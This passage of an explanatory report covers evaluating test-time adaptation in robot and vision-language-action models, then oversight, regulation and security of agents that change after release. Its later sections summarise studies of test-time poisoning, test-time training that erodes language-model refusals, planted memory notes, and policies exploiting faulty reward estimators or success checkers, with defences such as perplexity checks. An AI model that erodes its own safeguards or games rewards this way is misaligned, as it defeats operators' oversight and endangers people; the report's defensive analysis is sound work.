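| Extra training before use | The same design with and without that training, both frozen |
| Added computation or attempts | The same frozen model with and without them |
| Adaptation | Frozen and adapted versions with equal computation and attempts |

*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the first of these comparisons. A redesigned π0.5 scored 1.8 points above the original and 3.6 points above a copy of the original given the same amount of extra training. The extra training lowered the copy's score, so it doesn't explain the redesigned model's gain. The comparison wasn't fully matched, because the two designs trained different sets of parameters.

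*Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) separates computation from adaptation. The VLA proposes eight plans, a second network scores them, and the arm carries out a weighted average. After ten attempts at a task, the system trains LoRA matrices on the averaged plans from successful attempts. A control version is trained on the VLA's successful single plans instead. The tests use new starting conditions.

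| Training during use | One plan per decision | Eight plans per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| On its own successful plans | 63.7% | 80.8% |
| On successful averaged plans | 70.6% | 82.3% |

Computing eight plans adds 22.3 points without any adaptation. Adaptation adds only about 6 points when eight plans are computed both with and without it. The 28-point difference between the top-left and bottom-right figures includes both gains, so it overstates the effect of adaptation.

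Hiratsuka and colleagues deliberately started from a VLA with little training. With a better-trained one, adaptation raised single-plan success only from 83.2% to 86.2%. The averages also combine gains and losses across tasks. In the eight-plan comparison, 24 tasks improved, 6 stayed the same and 10 got worse.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a frozen model and an adapted one each succeed in about 40% of 240 independent runs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between them, is

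SE = √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 240) = 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. A measured gain of 3 points, about the size of TT-VLA's average gains, then has a 95% confidence interval from −5.8 to 11.8 points. It isn't distinguishable from chance.

To detect a true rise from 40% to 43%, engineers need to choose a significance level and a power, which is the probability of detecting a gain that exists. For a 5% level and 80% power, the number of runs per version is

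n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs per task for differences below 10 points. With 100 runs, one success rate near 50% can be estimated to within about 10 points, but the difference between two independent rates only to within about 14, so 100 runs are too few to detect most differences below 10 points.

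### Paired runs and pooled tasks

Pairing removes some of the chance variation. Both versions attempt the same task from the same starting position, and the analysis uses the pairs in which only one version succeeds. If u is the share of pairs in which only the adapted version succeeds and d the share in which only the frozen one does, then

SE = √[(u + d − (u − d)²) ÷ n]

With u = 9% and d = 6%, the gain is again 3 points, but the standard error for 240 pairs is only 2.5 points. Detecting the gain requires about 1,300 pairs, compared with 4,200 independent runs per version.

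Pairing helps only if the two versions usually get the same result. If their results were unrelated, about 48% of pairs would differ and pairing would not help. In TTT-VLA's paired test, 32% differed, so pairing reduced the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.0 points. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* compared its new model with the original π0.5, and 11% of 10,030 pairs differed. The new model alone succeeded in 661 pairs and the original alone in 484, which was enough to establish a 1.8-point gain (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

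Pooling 15 tasks, each with 240 independent runs per version, also reduces the standard error of the average gain to 4.5 ÷ √15, or 1.2 points. A 3-point average gain would then be clear, but it wouldn't show which tasks improved. Testing the 15 tasks separately at the 5% level would give a 54% chance of at least one false finding if adaptation did nothing. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) points out that pooling treats results from different tasks as interchangeable.

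These calculations overstate the evidence when updates persist, because one bad update can worsen every later run. Suppose the 240 runs come from 12 streams of 20, and results within a stream have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 240 runs provide about as much evidence as 83 independent ones. Engineers should therefore restart the whole adaptation process many times, with the conditions in different orders.

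Published results seldom allow such checks. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan et al., 2026) examines claims of a new best result on robot benchmarks. The published scores were enough to establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed improvements on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv. The other gains may still be real. A paired test needs the result of every run, and most papers publish only averages, so the paper recommends that benchmarks require per-run results.

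A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that an update is harmless either. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) notes that the test may have been too small. If two versions succeed equally often in 80 paired runs and their outcomes differ in only four pairs, the adapted version could still be about 5 percentage points worse. To claim that an update does no harm, evaluators need to set a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points, and do enough runs to rule out a larger loss.

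### What ten real trials can show

In ten independent trials, five successes give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for the true success rate, seven give 40% to 89%, and ten give 72% to 100% (*LLMs as MDP Designers*, 2026).

In the earlier nesting-doll test, RoboFoundry succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the VLA alone in three. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and a gap of eight to two or larger about 2% of the time. Ten trials per version are therefore enough to detect a very large improvement, but not the gains of a few percentage points that are common in test-time adaptation.

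Running 30 trials narrows the interval around a measured success rate, but the interval remains wide. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), 20 successes in 30 trials gave an interval from 49% to 81%. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. According to *Physical AI*, a system that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

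Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that saves up to 32% of trials. Stopping an ordinary test at the first favourable result would produce too many false findings. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to measures with more detail than success or failure. For the delivery robot, engineers would detect a small improvement sooner by measuring the stopping error in centimetres than by counting missed doors.

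The order of the trials matters too. If a robot crosses the courtyard with the frozen model in the morning and the adapted one in the afternoon, the paving may have dried in between. Mixing the trials of the two versions in random order prevents the effect of drier paving from being mistaken for a benefit of adaptation.

### Recordings, simulators and physical trials

*DeepInsight II* (2026) notes that a robot's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Testing an update on recorded data, in simulation and in physical trials therefore measures different things.

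| Test | Question it can answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Does the update improve predictions on a fixed set of inputs? | The updated agent's actions can't change what comes next |
| Simulation | Does the agent perform better when its actions affect its inputs? | The simulator may leave out or misrepresent the shift |
| Physical trials | Does the agent perform better with its real body and surroundings? | Few trials, and conditions that nobody can repeat exactly |

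Recordings are useful for finding programming errors and comparing prediction losses, because every version gets the same data. They can also supply answers that the deployed agent would not have, as the recorded human driver did for P²-TTA.

Simulation allows thousands of paired runs, including runs that end in a crash, but its physics may not suit the question being studied. LIBERO's movable objects weigh between 5 and 136 grams. In a pilot test for *RoboAda*, making them 20 times heavier and cutting friction to a tenth didn't change the frozen model's success. Such a test would provide little evidence about whether adaptation helps on wet paving.

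A benchmark can also make a model look more capable than it is. Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a small network that couldn't read instructions and received only a number for each task, yet it scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four task groups. On CALVIN, another benchmark, one policy completed an average of 4.17 out of five tasks with the official block positions, but only 3.14 with other positions from the training range. An adaptation method could likewise fit a benchmark's few fixed scenes, so the final test should use scenes that the updates never included.

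The score itself may be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) documents defects in the programs that check whether a simulated run succeeded. A method that learns from a defective checker's output could learn to exploit the defect.

Engineers can combine simulated and real trials by averaging many simulated results, then correcting the average by the difference between real and simulated results on a smaller set of matched trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to draw valid conclusions from such combined data. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that pairing real trials with simulated ones reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when their results are strongly correlated, and not at all when the correlation is near zero.

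Learned simulators are another way to estimate success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video model predicted how runs would unfold from the first image and the policy's actions. Its estimated success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. But the model received the actions as a finished sequence, so the comparison doesn't test closed-loop use, in which the policies would react to the predicted images. A strong correlation across six policies also doesn't show that the model could detect a 3-point gain from an update.

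### Which gains survived equal conditions

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models on 15 image datasets. Every method started with the same weights and used the same text template. Methods that adapt to one picture at a time received the same 64 altered copies of each picture. Methods that learn from a stream received the pictures one at a time, in the same order. Each method used the settings its developers had recommended.

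The next table shows some results for one version of CLIP. "Specialised" is an average over ten datasets on subjects such as flowers and aircraft, and "shifted" is an average over four altered versions of ImageNet, a standard image collection. TPT, C-TPT and TPS adapt to each picture separately, while BoostAdapter and ECALP also use information from earlier pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, specialised | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, specialised |
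|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| TPT | 57.8% | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| TPS | 56.9% | 43.8% | 21.2% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 44.9% | 17.3% |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 42.5% | 32.2% |

Most of the gains over unadapted CLIP remained, but later methods improved little on TPT, an early method. None of the later single-image methods beat it on the specialised datasets. With SigLIP, a different vision-language model, TPT was the only one of seven methods to raise average accuracy on the specialised datasets, by 0.2 points. On the shifted datasets, adaptation raised SigLIP's accuracy by up to 5.1 points.

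Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. Sheng and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group b contains n_b of the N predictions. If the model is 90% confident in one group but right only 60% of the time, that group has an error of 30 points. Every method they measured made calibration worse on average, and ECALP, the most accurate on the specialised datasets, had the largest error. A robot that asks for help when its confidence falls below 70% would ask too rarely after such an update.

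The single-picture methods also became worse at distinguishing familiar kinds of object from unfamiliar ones. The probability that a familiar object got a higher confidence score than an unfamiliar one fell from 66.2% to between 62.1% and 65.6%.

Adaptation sometimes made CLIP more robust to deliberate attacks, an exception to the paper's general conclusion that adaptation makes models less trustworthy. When Sheng and colleagues altered pictures slightly to fool CLIP, the unadapted model got 1.8% right. Four of the eight adaptation methods left accuracy nearly unchanged, and the other four raised it to between 9.8% and 37.7%. The attacks targeted unadapted CLIP, however, so an attacker who knew the adaptation method might do more damage. Attacked pictures in a stream also lowered accuracy on the normal pictures by more than 1 point for five of the eight methods, possibly because those methods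 had stored the attacked pictures in memory.

### The case that the benchmarks are too narrow

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only classification and left out methods that use extra resources, such as large language models. Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, attribute many failures to the usual objective, minimising entropy, which they argue is a poor fit for CLIP because CLIP was trained to match pictures with texts. They therefore see weak results with entropy as no reason to dismiss adaptation with a better-matched loss.

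Huang and colleagues object to the way the 2025 benchmark groups methods, and tested more than 20 methods on a wider range of shifts. TPS did best on altered versions of ImageNet, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 63.0%. OnZeta did best on specialised datasets, raising accuracy from 63.8% to 69.4%. On corrupted images, which the 2025 benchmark didn't include, DeYO raised accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0%, but it gained only 0.7 points on the altered ImageNet sets. Testing on only one kind of shift can therefore make a useful method look ineffective.

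Other critics think the usual tests are too easy. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that earlier work often assumed every class would be present in the test data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-tailed Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* that most evaluations use nearly balanced classes, whereas a few classes may dominate in real use. Huang and colleagues also found that when TPT kept its updates without resets, its accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%.

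For robots, the strongest reply is that they can measure the results of their actions, which a picture classifier can't do. RoboAda's 36.6-point gain came from such measurements, although the tests used large artificial shifts in simulation. Its developers also tested it on LIBERO-MAX, a 2026 benchmark that moves objects or changes the scene during a run. When they added hidden physical shifts, RoboAda raised the average success rate of five models from 13.5% to 35.6%. It made little difference without those shifts, because it corrects how the arm carries out a plan but doesn't change the model's perception.

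## Supervising and approving an agent that changes after release

Whoever approves the delivery robot relies on tests of one set of weights. If the robot keeps updating itself, its weights will be different a month later, and the test results will apply to an earlier model. The robots in a fleet also become different from one another, because each learns from the corridors and doorways it uses. Fifty robots that each commit one lasting update a week produce 2,600 versions in a year. Detecting a 3-point gain took about 1,300 paired runs in the earlier example, so testing every version that carefully would take about 3.4 million paired runs.

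Drift also weakens the evidence from ordinary operation. If identical robots work for a combined N hours without a collision, their collision rate is below about 3 ÷ N per hour, with 95% confidence. Fifty robots with 100 collision-free hours each have 5,000 hours in total, which rules out rates above about one collision per 1,667 hours. If the robots have changed so much that one robot's record can't be used to estimate another's collision rate, each robot's 100 hours rule out only rates above about one per 33 hours. A real fleet falls in between, since its robots share most of their model weights.

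### Manipulated test data

An adapting model may learn from an altered image and then misread unaltered ones as well, whereas a frozen model that misreads an altered image can still read the next one correctly.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), an attacker altered some of the pictures in an image classifier's test stream but couldn't choose where in the stream they appeared. A small share of altered pictures significantly degraded the model under all four adaptation methods, including Tent. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measures the damage by the error rate on ordinary users' unaltered pictures. This is the relevant measure whenever several users or robots depend on one adapting model.

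The effect can also be mild, as in the benchmark by Sheng and colleagues. That benchmark used attacks designed to fool the original model rather than corrupt its updates, which may explain the difference.

Most safeguards against drift are designed for accidental causes rather than deliberate attacks. A confidence filter lets through any altered image that the model classifies confidently, and a reset limits how long the harm lasts without preventing it. An acceptance test gives better protection if its data come from a source the attacker can't reach, such as the engineers' own recordings. Protection against attacks matters more for a robot than for a web service, because anyone who can change the robot's surroundings can change its camera images without touching its software.

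### Loss of safety training

Some robots interpret spoken or written instructions with a language model trained to refuse harmful ones. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether updating a model during use weakens such refusals. They gave 50 harmful requests to seven language models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and collected ten answers to each request. A request counted as a failure if the model complied at least once.

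In the mildest test, the model took a few gradient steps to better predict the text of the request, answered, then returned to its original weights. With LoRA, the average failure rate rose from 4% to 17%. The training text contained no harmful answers, so the update alone weakened the refusals. The two largest models barely changed. One never rose above its original 2%, and the other rose from 4% to at most 8%. When an attacker also controlled the training material, the average failure rate exceeded 90%, and the largest models failed too.

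More training did not always do more damage. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the failure rate rose from zero to 16% after one step but was only 2% after five. An operator who tests a single setting could therefore miss the problem. Updates on one request can make a model produce nonsense, which automatic graders sometimes mistake for compliance. Antonelli and colleagues corrected for this error, which would have inflated failure rates by up to 13 percentage points.

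A car that adjusts its normalisation layers to fog has no refusal behaviour that adaptation could weaken, so these results matter mainly for robots whose language models keep learning, for example from people's corrections. Such a robot may be at greater risk than the models in the experiments because it keeps its updates between requests.

As a first defence, Antonelli and colleagues propose that the provider keep a private set of harmful texts and measure the model's perplexity on them before and after each update. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it falls when the model predicts a text better. If the average loss drops from 2.0 to 1.5, perplexity drops from 7.4 to 4.5, and the provider can reject the update. The check caught the basic attacks with few false alarms, but the researchers doubt that it would stop attackers who adapt to it.

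Restoring a model's refusals may not restore its safety in other respects. *The Missing Half* (2026) examined risky behaviour that arises during training. The researchers trained versions of three models on 100 harmful answers, and other versions on 100 refusals plus 100 helpful answers to harmless questions. Refusal training did not reliably reduce the risky behaviour, which could also appear without any harmful training. An update therefore needs separate tests for refusals and for other kinds of unsafe behaviour.

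### Exploited rewards

A learned reward can train a policy badly even without an attacker. The progress estimator in EVOLVE-VLA can overrate a failed attempt, and the way the method compares attempts can magnify the error. Suppose a robot makes eight attempts, and seven get the same rating while the eighth fails but gets a higher one. The formula for A_i then gives the failed attempt a score of √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others about −0.38. The scores are the same whether the gap in ratings is 2 points or 40, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. The next update makes the failed attempt's actions more likely.

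EVOLVE-VLA improved on average despite its poor estimator, so occasional errors need not ruin training. Errors that the policy can reproduce are more dangerous, because each update makes the overrated behaviour more common. Attackers can also exploit rewards. Antonelli and colleagues cite experiments by Khattar and colleagues (2026) in which instructions planted during test-time reinforcement learning strengthened harmful tendencies that a language model already had.

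Operators can check the estimator's reward against independent evidence, such as a door scanner that registers each parcel. They can also have people review the highest-rated runs first, since exploits tend to appear there. The estimator should stay fixed while the policy learns, because errors in the two could otherwise reinforce each other.

### What an operator can require

A hospital that buys adaptive robots can't inspect every update, but it can write conditions into the contract. Each covers part of the risk:

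| Requirement | What it achieves | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded set of changeable parameters | Limits what an update can reach | Harm from small sets: Tent can collapse while changing only scales and offsets |
| A separate, fixed safety controller | Slows or stops the robot whatever the policy proposes | Hazards that its sensors miss, and assumptions that go out of date |
| Signed snapshots | Show who approved a version and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the version is safe, and any change made between snapshots |
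| Logs that allow a replay | Let investigators reproduce a decision | Prevention, since the logs help only afterwards |
| Limits on sharing updates | Keep a local mistake from reaching the whole fleet | Mistakes that many robots make independently |
| A tested way back | Restores a known version quickly | Damage already done, and conditions that no longer suit the old version |

The bound on parameters has to cover their total change. The limit in P²-TTA moves with its reference values, so it still allows slow drift. A limit on the distance from the approved weights would bound that drift.

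Replaying a decision requires a log that contains the camera images and identifies the exact weights, the internal state, the contents of the context, the random numbers and when each update took effect. The images take up most of the space. Three cameras needed 100 megabits per second in the tests by Pohland and colleagues. At that rate, an hour of driving fills 45 gigabytes. The LoRA matrices for 100 large weight matrices fill only 26 megabytes. A robot can therefore store every version of its LoRA matrices and keep only the images recorded around incidents.

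Sharing updates across a fleet needs its own limits because one robot's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose ten robots use the same braking distance, and one with a faulty sensor proposes braking 20 metres later while the other nine propose no change. Averaging the proposals would make every robot brake 2 metres later, while taking the median would leave the distance unchanged. But the median would also ignore a single robot that had correctly detected ice. Releasing each shared update to a few robots first limits the damage from a bad one, but it also delays good corrections.

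An approved version of an agent should include its notes, stored examples and settings as well as its weights. A stored rule such as "braking at 4 metres is enough" can change a robot's behaviour without changing any weights, so a signature that covers only the weights would not detect the change. Rollback has to restore all of these, because a restored model that reads the faulty version's notes may repeat its mistakes. Notes are also a security risk, since anyone who can place text where the robot will store it may be able to plant one.

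European rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, already include some comparable duties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires an operating manual that names the people responsible and sets out how they will assess planned changes to the operating conditions. The approval tests must show that a person can override or deactivate the system from outside the car.

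### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements, after any substantial modification. Article 43.4 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes. A new intended purpose, or a new software architecture that may affect compliance, makes the system legally a new one.

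The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so a provider that documents only the training procedure may have documented too little. Stronger documentation would state which parameters can change and how far, the learning signal, the acceptance test, and the range of behaviour the tests covered. Open-ended learning from whatever the robot encounters would be hard to describe this way.

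*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system in the second group is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Safety components include any component whose failure endangers people, so the policy that steers a robot among pedestrians would normally qualify.

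Most vehicles, drones and service robots, however, fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, and Article 43.4 is not among them. Sector law has to supply the other requirements. Motor vehicles and drones were in Section B from the start, and the July amendment moved machinery there, a category that includes most service robots.

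For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the sector's own regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They don't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the exception for planned learning, so the exception doesn't automatically carry over to a delivery robot. A robot that is legally a medical device stays in Section A. If it needs a third-party assessment, the Act, including the exception, applies to it directly.

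Under the amendment, if the first unit of a type and model reaches the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once that model's design changes significantly. For an adaptive robot in Section A, the likely dispute is whether its learned updates add up to such a change.

### Aviation rules for drones

The same amendment requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at two levels, AI that assists people and AI that works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply this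 general framework to each branch of aviation.

Those levels describe how people and AI share the work, not whether the model may change in flight. A developer can't rely on them as permission for a drone to adapt its weights without a person involved, and would do better to plan for a fixed model and ask EASA about learning in operation before designing it in. Updating an estimate of the wind during flight, as Neural-Fly does, may be easier to justify than changing network weights, because the network stays frozen and O'Connell and colleagues proved a bound on the drone's error.

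### UN rules and standards for road vehicles

In June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States. The United Nations (2026) sent its members the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December. For the global technical regulation, each country then decides how much to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator.

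Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The rules depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

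This approach could suit an adaptive vehicle better than a single test, because a safety case can include the update procedure and monitoring can reveal drift. But it doesn't permit unrestricted learning. Guidance that the same UN forum adopted in June 2024 recommends that developers validate AI before deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, updates from AI functions must also not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. How large a change must be to count as significant is still under discussion, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for future work.

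Existing rules on software updates are designed for a slower process than on-board adaptation. Industry slides in ITU's *Artificial Intelligence and technical regulations* (2021) describe the steps under UN Regulations 155 and 156, which cover cybersecurity and software updates. The vehicle sends data to the manufacturer, which develops and tests an update. If the update affects the vehicle's approval, an independent technical service also tests it, and the authority grants a new approval before the software reaches the vehicle under a new identification number. A model that takes a gradient step several times a second can't go through this process each time. The manufacturer would need approval for the range of possible changes, or would have to prevent those changes from affecting certified functions.

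Technical standards help build the safety case. The road-vehicle standard on AI safety addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults (BSI, *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*). It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not cover drones or hospital robots. A UN working group on AI is reviewing this and other standards, including ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

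Approval authorities may find such a safety case hard to judge. They lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, which summarises the proposal for the working group. The group now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The main rules for each kind of machine in the EU are therefore:

| Machine | Main rules | What they mean for learning in use |
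|---|---|---|
| Car, bus or lorry | EU vehicle approval and UN regulations | Significant changes to certified functions need renewed certification |
| Drone | EU aviation law and EASA's specifications | EASA's two levels of AI don't in themselves permit it |
| Service robot that counts as machinery | EU machinery law, with AI requirements to apply by 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's exception for planned learning doesn't carry over automatically |
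| Robot that counts as a medical device and needs third-party assessment | Medical-device law and the AI Act directly | Changes that the provider planned, documented and had assessed need no new assessment |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups think delivery robots and urban shuttles may need their own vehicle category. The EU also still limits driverless cars to 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. A March 2026 regulation made the first exception, for valet parking at speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour.

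### The case for freezing and its limits

The main argument for freezing safety-critical models is that it yields better evidence about them. Every hour a frozen fleet operates adds to the record of the same model, and investigators can reproduce its decisions more easily. Freezing also prevents anyone from corrupting the model's weights through the data it receives in operation. It often sacrifices little performance, and some adaptation methods that help greatly under shifts, such as GrBAL, reduce performance when conditions have not shifted. Developers can still improve a frozen model by retraining it elsewhere and seeking approval for a new release.

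But a frozen model can become unsafe while its weights stay exactly as approved. A car's shortest stopping distance is

d = v² ÷ (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 30 kilometres per hour and μ = 0.7, the car needs 5.1 metres. If rain and worn tyres halve μ, it needs 10.1 metres. A car that still starts braking 5.1 metres before an obstacle then hits it at about 21 kilometres per hour. The approval tests may have been entirely sound for dry roads and new tyres.

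Part of this conflict disappears if the fixed controller takes measurements as inputs. The formula for d can stay frozen while μ is estimated from recent wheel slip, within limits engineers set beforehand. When no recent measurement exists, the controller assumes poor grip. An approval authority can test this rule over the whole range of μ before release, which it can't do for weights that the agent will learn only after release.

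This works only for quantities that somebody thought to measure. A new kind of road user or a gradually failing camera may require a new release, so approval of a frozen model should depend on continued monitoring and a safe response, such as slowing down, when conditions leave the tested range. Lasting weight updates are easier to accept where a mistake would cause a delay rather than put people at risk. The delivery robot could learn which door a ward's staff prefer, while a fixed controller, supplied with current grip measurements, keeps final control over speed and braking.
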